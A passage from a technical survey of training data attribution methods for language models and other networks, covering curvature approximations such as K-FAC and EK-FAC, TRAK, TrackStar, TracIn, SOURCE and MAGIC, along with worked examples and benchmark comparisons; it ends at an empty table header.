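At each token, the gradient of such a matrix is the outer product of two short vectors. One is the layer's input *a*, with 768 numbers, and the other is the gradient *g* of the loss at the layer's output, with 3,072. K-FAC assumes that *a* and *g* are statistically independent, in which case the block factorises:

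block ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*, with *A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *S* = average of *gg*ᵀ.

One pass over the training data is enough to estimate the two factors, which have 10 million entries in total. This pass uses labels sampled from the model's predictions instead of the real labels, because the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy is an average over those predictions.

Inverting the block takes four steps.

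1. Find the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*, with eigenvalues *αⱼ* and *σₖ*.
2. Rewrite the gradient matrix in terms of these eigenvectors.
3. Divide entry (*j*, *k*) by *αⱼσₖ* + *λ*.
4. Convert the result back.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and two entries of the rewritten gradient both equal 6. If the curvature *αⱼσₖ* is 2 for the first and 0.01 for the second, they become 2.9 and 55. Without damping, they would become 3 and 600. Damping therefore hardly changes the entries for steep directions but limits how much those for flat directions can dominate the score.

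EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the eigenvectors but replaces the products *αⱼσₖ*, which rely on the independence assumption, with direct measurements of the average square of each rewritten gradient entry. For the matrix above, this takes another pass over the data and stores 2.4 million more numbers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. They explicitly targeted the PBRF, using the damped matrix *G* + *λI*.

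The factors are small, but each training example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing one for every example is impractical. Grosse and colleagues instead compute each training gradient once for a whole batch of queries, then discard it. They compress the queries' gradients so that the batch fits in memory. Each new batch requires another full pass over the training data.

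### Random projection, TRAK and TrackStar

Another way to save space is to multiply every gradient by a fixed random matrix *P* that shrinks it to *k* numbers. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the short vectors can replace the gradients in every later query. For a weight matrix, *P* can act on each side separately. With 64 dimensions per side, the gradient of the 768 by 3,072 matrix shrinks from 2.4 million numbers to 4,096.

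Park and colleagues' TRAK combines projection with a linearised model. Close to *θ̂*, a network's output is approximately a linear function of its parameters, with the output's gradient playing the part of the input features. Training such a model to classify is logistic regression, which meets the assumptions of the influence function. Let *f* be the log-odds of the right answer, *φᵢ* = *P*∇*f*(*zᵢ*) the projected gradient of training example *i*, and *pᵢ* the probability that the network gives to that example's right answer. The score for a query is

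*φ*(query)ᵀ (Σ *φⱼφⱼ*ᵀ)⁻¹ *φᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*).

The last factor gives little weight to training examples that the network predicts correctly with high confidence. TRAK averages over several independently trained networks. For each network, it stores *k* numbers per training example and an inverse matrix with *k*² entries. Training the networks takes most of the computation.

TrackStar (Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for tracing what a language model learned in pretraining, and it needs only one trained model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps.

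1. Divide each gradient by the optimiser's running estimate of its typical size, then project it. (Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the division in their own tests.)
2. Average the products *φφ*ᵀ over the training examples to get a matrix *R*₁, and over the queries to get *R*₂.
3. Mix them as *R* = (1 − *α*)*R*₁ + *αR*₂. TrackStar chooses *α* automatically to reduce the weight of the 1,000 directions that most dominate the queries' gradients.
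4. Score each example by the cosine similarity between *R*^(−1/2)*φ*(query) and *R*^(−1/2)*φ*(*z*).

*R* uses the real labels, so it resembles the Hessian only loosely. Because the cosine discards the gradients' lengths, the scores can rank examples but can't predict how much the loss would change.

| Method | Substitute for *H* | Storage | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Identity matrix | *k* numbers per example if projected | None |
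| K-FAC | *A* ⊗ *S* for each weight matrix | Two small matrices per weight matrix | One pass over the data |
| EK-FAC | The same, with measured eigenvalues | As K-FAC, plus one number per weight | Two passes |
| TRAK | Σ *φφ*ᵀ | *k* numbers per example and network, plus *k*² per network | Several trained networks, one pass for each |
| TrackStar | Mixed average of *φφ*ᵀ | *k* numbers per example, plus *R* | One pass over the data and queries |

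K-FAC and EK-FAC can also use projection, but the order of curvature correction and projection matters because the factors describe the full-sized gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues describe one version that applies the correction before projecting, and a faster one that merges the two operations. The faster version works only with K-FAC, since EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues don't split into one part per side.

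### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that effort spent on better approximations of the Hessian might be wasted, since influence scores could be robust to some errors in it and very sensitive to others. Sindlinger and colleagues report that K-FAC and EK-FAC had a lower approximation error than the identity matrix in their tests.

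In *DATTRI-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison of attribution scores with the effects of actual removals. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models on 512 short texts, in 16 updates. For each of 50 randomly chosen texts, they replayed the training without it and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes, and the time taken to compute scores for all 64 held-out texts.

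| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full-sized | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

Full-sized EK-FAC beats TrackStar on every model, but on the largest its lead is small and the projected version does worse than TrackStar. Projection made EK-FAC 27 times faster on OLMo-3 but reduced its correlation by a quarter. TrackStar ran in different software, so its times aren't directly comparable. The comparison doesn't include gradient similarity, so it doesn't show how much the curvature itself contributes. Methods that follow the training run did better still on GPT-2, reaching 0.845. That is unsurprising after only 16 updates, when the model is far from a minimum and the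 order of the updates still matters.

Other results are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) also found EK-FAC closer than TrackStar to leave-one-out retraining in fine-tuning, but that Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own retrieval tests, on models they trained from scratch, gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

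EK-FAC did barely better than K-FAC in those tests. On average, 56.1% of EK-FAC's ten top-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern in question, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC, and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores was at least 0.97. How the program applied the curvature made a much bigger difference. Scores from batched queries with compressed gradients had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the projected versions, although this check covered just 16 pairs of sentences per pattern. A crude curvature correction seems worth having for language models, but the evidence for using much more computation to refine it is weak, and an extra approximation made for speed can easily undo the benefit.

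### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods included four gradient methods, one with a Hessian correction, and others based on the model's internal activations, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods' orderings of training documents was negligible, so a fast method of one kind is poor at shortlisting documents for a slow method of another.

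More surprisingly, gradient scores with and without the Hessian correction also had a negligible rank correlation on average. A 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found that some gradient methods agreed closely with Hessian-based ones. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could predict fairly well which of two documents the corrected scores would rank higher from only the difference between their uncorrected scores. They conclude that the correction changes the overall ranking but preserves judgements about pairs.

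Their predictor suggests another explanation for an average correlation near zero, which is that the two rankings agree on some texts and are roughly reversed on others. The predictor is a logistic regression with one input and no intercept, fitted separately for each test text, so it can do little more than keep the uncorrected order or reverse it. If it predicts pairs well, the two rankings must be strongly related on that text, either positively or negatively. A reversal would matter a great deal to someone deciding which documents to delete, because the most helpful documents under one method would be the most harmful under the other.

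### Software for large models

Two libraries from 2026 make these methods available for large models. One is Bergson, by Quirke and colleagues, which stores gradients on disk for reuse and can spread the work over several machines. It includes the first open-source versions of TrackStar, MAGIC and SOURCE. The last two trace influence through the training run.

Liu and colleagues built dattri-LLM, which collects gradients from an existing training program without changes to its code. It often avoids building a gradient at all. Since the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of outer products over tokens, the library can keep the vectors *aₜ* and *gₜ* and compute the dot product of two gradients as

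Σ (*aₜ* · *a′ₛ*)(*gₜ* · *g′ₛ*),

where the sum runs over every pair of a token *t* in one text and a token *s* in the other. For the 768 by 3,072 matrix, the vectors take less space than the full gradient for texts of up to 614 tokens. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so for long texts it is faster to build the gradients. The library estimates both costs for each layer and picks the lower one. This choice doesn't affect the scores.

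Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM averages 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. They also used it to run K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four high-end processors. Part of the throughput advantage comes from projection, which dattri-LLM used in the comparison while the Bergson and Kronfluence libraries used full-sized curvature factors. When all three used full-sized K-FAC factors on a model with 410 million parameters, dattri-LLM took 134 seconds, Bergson 194 and Kronfluence 201.

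Even when the model fits into memory, scoring its training data can take a long time. On the 110-billion-parameter model, K-FAC processed about 3,000 tokens per second (5.9 texts of 512 tokens each). At that rate, a pass over a trillion tokens of pretraining data would take the four processors about ten years. Sindlinger and colleagues had to sample even for their far smaller models, scoring about 5 million sentences at a time, and a method that scores only a sample cannot find influential examples outside it.

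## Tracing influence back through the training run

A training example's effect on the final model depends on when it appeared in the run, which updates followed, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). But influence functions give two examples the same score if their gradients at the final parameters are the same, even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last. Some methods therefore trace each example's effect through the training run.

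### A run of two steps

Suppose a model has a single parameter *θ* that starts at 0. It trains with a learning rate of 0.5 and the loss ½(*θ* − *x*)², first on *x* = 2 and then on *x* = 4.

1. At *θ* = 0, the gradient for the first example is 0 − 2 = −2, so *θ* rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. At *θ* = 1, the gradient for the second example is 1 − 4 = −3, so *θ* rises by 1.5 and ends at 2.5.

Now multiply each example's gradient by a weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 without the example. The final parameter is then

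*θ* = *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − ½*w*₁*w*₂.

At *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, the derivatives are 0.5 and 1.5. They match the effects of removing each example alone, since the run ends at 2.5 with both examples, at 2 without the first, and at 1 without the second. Removing both leaves *θ* at 0, a change of 2.5, while the two separate effects add up to only 2. The interaction term at the end of the formula accounts for the difference.

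The first example moved *θ* by 1, but only half of that remains, because the second step pulls *θ* towards 4 and pulls less when *θ* is already closer. The order of the examples matters for the same reason. If *x* = 4 comes first, the run ends at *θ* = 2, the effect of the 4 falls to 1 and the effect of the 2 falls to zero.

For the original run, the influence function at *θ* = 2.5 predicts that removing the 2 would raise *θ* by 0.25, but removing it actually lowers *θ* by 0.5. The predicted direction would be right for a model trained to the minimum of its loss, where the 2 lowers the mean, but this run took only two steps from zero, and the 2 raised *θ* throughout.

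With many parameters, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies any earlier change by *I* − *ηH*, where *η* is the learning rate and *H* is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. With one example per step, removing the example at step *k* from a run of *T* steps therefore shifts the final parameters by about

*ηₖ* (*I* − *η*_{T−1}*H*_{T−1}) … (*I* − *η*_{k+1}*H*_{k+1}) *gₖ*,

where *gₖ* is the example's gradient at step *k*. Researchers call this calculation unrolled differentiation. In a direction with curvature *σ*, each later step keeps a share 1 − *ησ* of the change. At a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred later steps keep 99% of a change where the curvature is 0.001, but only 0.6% where it is 0.5.

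The formula is different for AdamW, the optimiser used to train most language models. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so removing an example also alters later updates through those averages.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which leaves out the long product. In its ideal form, the score of a training example is the total drop in the query's loss over all the steps that used the example. If each step uses one example, the scores of all examples add up exactly to the drop in the query's loss over the whole run. For small steps, each drop is about

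*ηₜ* ∇*L*(query, *θₜ*) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θₜ*),

so TracIn adds up these products, divided by the batch size when a step uses several examples. In a small network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

If the output in the two-step example is *θ* itself, the products are 1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5, the whole distance that *θ* moved. But the first product is twice the effect of removing the first example, because TracIn ignores how the second step shrinks the first step's effect. Its scores divide up what happened during training rather than predicting what would have happened without an example. Garima and colleagues prefer this, because leave-one-out effects can miss training examples that duplicate each other.

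Computing every product would mean replaying the whole run for each new query, so the practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints affects the result. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. When Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one.

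With several checkpoints, the first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. This is weak evidence that TracIn predicts the result of retraining. The test ranks each example by its influence on its own loss, which for TracIn is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. A wrong label can produce a large gradient even if the score predicts retraining poorly.

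### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation normally requires every intermediate state of the training run. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case where it had been applied exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints.

1. Divide the run into segments, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, or early and late training.
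2. Treat the learning rate, the average gradient and the average Hessian as constant within each segment. Estimate the last two from the segment's checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the Hessian.
3. Calculate the change an example causes within each segment, and the share of earlier changes that each segment keeps.
4. Multiply each segment's change by the shares that all later segments keep, then add up the results.

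For a segment of *K* steps, the share kept in a direction with curvature *σ* is about e^(−*ηKσ*). The change caused within the segment is the average gradient, divided by the number of training examples and multiplied by

(1 − e^(−*ηKσ*)) / *σ*.

This factor is close to the damped inverse from influence functions, 1/(*σ* + *λ*), with *λ* = 1/(*ηK*). The table compares the two for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which gives *λ* = 0.1.

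| Curvature | Share of earlier changes kept | SOURCE factor | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 9.95 | 9.90 |

An influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The comparison also gives a meaning to damping, which practitioners otherwise have to tune by hand. A short run or a low learning rate needs more damping, because the parameters move little in flat directions.

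More segments help when training has distinct stages. SOURCE can account for how much of a pretraining example's effect was erased by fine-tuning, whereas an influence function assumes that the final model is at a minimum for both datasets. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which makes SOURCE take about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC. It predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods on models of up to 120 million parameters, especially on models trained in stages or stopped before convergence. Because of the approximation, SOURCE can't distinguish two steps within a segment. It estimates an example's average effect over the possible orders of the segment's batches.

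### MAGIC

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids these approximations. It computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, which is called a metagradient because it is taken through the whole training run. If *sₜ* is the state at step *t* (the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps) and *w* is the vector of example weights, each update is *sₜ₊₁* = *hₜ*(*sₜ*, *w*). MAGIC computes the metagradient by working backwards through these updates, from the last step to the first.

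1. Start with *Δ_T*, the gradient of the output with respect to the final state.
2. For the last step, compute *βₜ* = ∇_w(*hₜ* · *Δₜ₊₁*), holding *Δₜ₊₁* constant. This is the effect of the weights through that step's update.
3. Compute *Δₜ* = ∇_s(*hₜ* · *Δₜ₊₁*), the sensitivity of the output to the state before the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier step, then add up all the *βₜ*.

In the two-step example, *Δ* starts at 1. The second step gives the 4 an effect of 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5 and reduces *Δ* to 0.5. The first step then gives the 2 an effect of 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

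Storing every state would take too much memory, so the REPLAY algorithm keeps only about log *T* of them and recomputes the rest as needed. In practice, a query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, a query took about 15 minutes on one processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC loses this advantage when there are many queries, because it needs a new backward pass for each one, while the other methods reuse most of their work.

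A derivative predicts the effect of removing training examples only if training is smooth, which here means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the metagradient. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. AdamW, for example, divides by the square root of its running average *v* of squared gradients, and the slope of √*v* is 1/(2√*v*). At *v* = 10⁻¹² the slope is 500,000, and adding 10⁻⁶ inside the root reduces it to 500. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't score the data used in those steps.

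When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. It also predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their order. Its accuracy fell as more data was removed, up to the tested maximum of 20%, as one would expect from a straight-line approximation. The Gemma result is for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that MAGIC can explain what a language model learned in pretraining.

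### One run or the average over runs

Because MAGIC fixes all the random choices, its scores describe one particular run. These scores are what someone needs to explain an existing model's error, but choosing data for the next model requires the average effect over many possible runs, which can be found by averaging exact scores over enough random seeds.

An example's average effect doesn't show how it changes the spread of outputs across training runs. Suppose two runs give outputs of 4 and 6 with a certain example, and 0 and 10 without it. The mean is 5 either way, so the example's average effect is zero, although it makes the outcome of training much more predictable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an example by how its removal changes the whole distribution of outputs over runs. The score can be the change in the mean,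 the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two runs above, removing the example raises the variance from 1 to 25, and the Wasserstein distance is 4.

They estimate the new distribution without retraining. They train several models, use unrolled differentiation to predict how each would change without the example, and compare the models' outputs with and without that change. The calculation runs forwards through training, carrying the change from each step to the next. One pass gives the effect of one training example on every query, whereas MAGIC's backward pass gives the effect of every training example on one query.

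In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein score changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images of handwritten digits that changed the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed these predicted effects. These tests used small models, and estimating each distribution takes several training runs.

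The same work offers a reason why influence functions can be useful even for networks that violate their usual assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss is not convex. The basic idea is visible with one parameter. If an example keeps coming up, what remains of its past effects is proportional to

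*η* + *η*(1 − *ησ*) + *η*(1 − *ησ*)² + … = 1/*σ*,

which is the inverse of the curvature.

### Sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of methods that follow the training run. They removed an example from a single update, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the resulting change in loss with the method's estimate. Many of these methods use the formula for plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that includes its running averages. The table shows some of the rank correlations between estimated and true effects.

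| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser improved every result, but accuracy remained poor at the highest learning rates for the digit classifier and Llama. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. Each step adds some error, and it adds more when the learning rate is high. These errors build up until the end of the run, so estimates are much better for examples near the end than for early ones. Numerical rounding and other hardware effects contributed little.

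They also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. In four tests on small networks, the rank correlation between its predictions and the true size of the errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

The build-up of error affects how far ahead to look. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose data during training, the best of the horizons they tried for the digit classifier was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. They didn't test MAGIC, which uses the right optimiser because it differentiates the actual AdamW update, but its predictions are still first-order.

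### MAGIC in pretraining

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal procedures and code traces. The models trained on multiplying and then adding, but the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying. MAGIC scored each block of 512 tokens.

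Scoring a full run failed. On the smaller model, the running metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor above 10⁵², far more than a single-precision number can hold, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the metagradient's size during the backward pass removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another.

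Each of the low scores comes from 12 retrained models, too few to rule out a true correlation as high as about 0.7. Capping also changes the derivative, so the test evaluates the cap as much as it evaluates MAGIC. Still, the test shows that a method that is exact in theory can fail to produce usable scores over a long training run.

Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues resumed training the larger model from each of four checkpoints for 100 steps on new text, and scored only the blocks from those steps. They then retrained each window 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

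| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

On the smaller model, the method failed over longer windows. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Scores from the dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero even for short windows, so following the training run clearly helped. The comparison doesn't include SOURCE, which exceeded a 24-hour limit before it finished preparing its first segment.

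The windows were run separately from the original training, with batches eight times as large and a constant learning rate. They explain changes in loss but not the jump in ability, because the model solved at most a few more test problems within any one window.

The smoothing constant inside AdamW's square root was hard to set. On the smaller model, leaving it out gave infinite or undefined scores even for a short window, while setting it to 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. Lee and colleagues tried 10⁻⁴ in the hope of stabilising the full-run scores, but the model then no longer learned the arithmetic.

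When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between runs was never above about 0.09. Suppose each run's effects are the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to that run. If two runs correlate at 0.08, even a perfect estimate of the common part would correlate with a single run at only √0.08, or about 0.28. Testing against a single run may therefore understate how well a method estimates average effects. This could explain some of the gap between MAGIC and earlier methods on CIFAR-10, though runs may agree more closely there.

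Patterns by format did carry over. Worked examples and isolated facts were usually at least twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, and each format's average score was close to zero. Adding up the scores would therefore suggest that deleting a whole format has little effect.

Actually deleting the data gave a different result. Lee and colleagues resumed training from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, this time for eight passes over the data. The model then solved an average of 148 problems when they removed random blocks, 126 when they removed the isolated facts and none when they removed the worked examples. Removing code traces or verbal procedures made little difference. Ranking the four formats by how much their removal hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them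 by their share of the most helpful blocks, but two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also have the same layout as the test problems, so removing them may have kept the model from learning the answer format as well as the arithmetic.

### Scoring many queries

MAGIC takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs per query, so 500 queries take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that differentiation is linear to reduce the number of backward passes, or replays. A replay that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their scores.

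Suppose the scores of three training examples are (1, 0, 2) for one query and (0, 3, 1) for another. Replaying the sum of the two queries once returns (1, 3, 3). The best estimate of each query's scores is then a multiple of that list, (0.37, 1.11, 1.11) for the first and (0.63, 1.89, 1.89) for the second. Finding the right multiples takes one more forward pass through training. After one replay, the estimated ranking of training examples is the same for both queries. Replaying each new combination of the queries lets the estimates differ in another way.

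The best combinations depend on what the scores are for. Chen and colleagues' MAGE method is designed for the smallest total error in the scores, which favours queries with large scores, while their SPELL method is designed for a high average LDS, which counts all queries equally. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | Story model, 50 replays | Story model, 100 replays |
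|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One query per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The story model is a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. With one replay for each of the 500 queries, MAGIC itself scored 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on the story model. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead, the score fell to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but was 0.996 on the story model, so the first-order approximation held over a wider range in this fine-tuning task than on CIFAR-10.

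SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's accuracy with a fifth of the replays. That may be enough to look for broad patterns across many predictions. When a few predictions matter individually, it makes more sense to use the replays to compute exact scores for them.

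## Testing data methods on known sources

Testing scores by retraining takes too much computation for large language models, so researchers often check whether a method can find documents they already know are relevant. Suppose a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". The method passes if it gives a high rank to a sentence saying that Carleton College is in the United States.

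Such a test mixes the question of which documents state the model's answer with the question of which documents caused the model to give it. If a hundred pages state where Carleton is, deleting any one of them may not change the answer. Pages about other American colleges may have made the model more likely to answer "USA", even though they don't mention Carleton.

Text search can show which documents support a prediction, but not which ones influenced it. The standard method is BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It never uses the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had trained on none of them. If BM25 scores best on a test, the test is measuring whether the text is relevant, regardless of whether it influenced the model.

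### Tracing facts

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) taught a pretrained model new facts so that they would know where it had learned them. They picked facts the model didn't know, fine-tuned it on sentences stating those facts, and tested how well each method could find the sentences. To save computation, they had the methods rank only a small set of candidates that always included the right sentences. BM25 did better than both TracIn and a method that compares the model's internal activations, even after the researchers tuned the settings of the other two.

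Two features of the test favoured BM25. The queries and the sentences often used the same words. The model may also have partly known some of the facts before fine-tuning, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. In that case, fine-tuning teaches the model little, and the sentence marked as correct has little influence. An accurate influence method would rank that sentence low and receive a lower score as a result.

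Their second dataset avoids both problems by using invented facts about 5,000 numbered entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations also come in several wordings. TracIn and the activation method were much more competitive with BM25 on these facts, especially when the wording varied.

Gradient methods can depend on surface wording too. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply after paraphrasing. It also reports that TracIn missed sentences that stated the right fact in a different question format. TracIn tended to return sentences with the same hidden word as the query, probably because predicting the same word produces similar gradients.

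In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on web text, then had each method search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. On average, only about 2.5 sentences stated each fact.

The number of candidates greatly affected the results. A method's score was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over all facts. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 on the full collection. Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, did far better than TRAK, but BM25 was still better at finding sentences that state the fact.

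### One more training step

Chang and colleagues also measured influence directly, with what they call a tail-patch.

1. Start from the fully trained model and keep the pretraining settings.
2. Take a single training step on one retrieved sentence.
3. Record the change in the probability of the right answer.
4. Do the same for each of the method's top ten sentences, starting from the original model each time, and average the changes.

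TrackStar did best on this measure, with an average change of +0.90% for its sentences, compared with +0.52% for sentences that state the fact and +0.41% for BM25's. The best evidence for a fact was therefore not the text that most strengthened the model's answer. Many of TrackStar's top results do state the fact, but others reinforce general expectations about a type of relation, or about common names and entities. Evidence for a fact and influence on the model's answer aligned more closely as the models grew and trained on more text.

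However, a tail-patch favours gradient methods. The drop in loss from one small step is roughly the gradient product that TracIn adds up, and TrackStar's score is a corrected version of that product. The test therefore partly checks TrackStar against the kind of step it was built to approximate. It also measures what a sentence would add to the finished model. In this experiment, the sentences came from Wikipedia and the model had trained on separate web pages, so the result can't show what the model had originally learned from those sentences.

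Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced whole sentences it had generated. They took one gradient step on all of a method's top results together and measured the relative change in the sentence's probability, whether up or down. With ten results, the change was 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random text.

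Several differences could explain the reversal. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's correction for the specific set of queries, which Chang and colleagues had added because the top results otherwise tended to resemble the question in wording. The reported changes in probability also have no direction, so text that makes the sentence less likely counts as much as text that makes it more likely. This can't fully explain the score for BM25's single best result, which changed the probability by an average of 159.1%. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so some of those changes must have been increases.

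Berdoz and colleagues then took a model trained on literary texts, removed the top-ranked passages from its training data and retrained it. Their method trains one copy of the model to make a generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Removing the method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the loss on the generated sentence more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding method. This is a more direct test of influence, but it covers only four generated sentences.

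### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues combined retrieval with retraining in a controlled study of pretraining data.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and filter out the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, with the same initial parameters.
3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
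4. Score training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The third step gives evidence that the model learned the answer from the filtered sentences, which a plain retrieval test has to assume.

They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 as a baseline. For grammar, each question is a pair of sentences, and the model is right if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Each training sentence's score is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the wrong one, so the effect of whatever the pair has in common largely cancels. The table shows the results at 5.6 billion tokens, in percent. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

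| Correct and wrong sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
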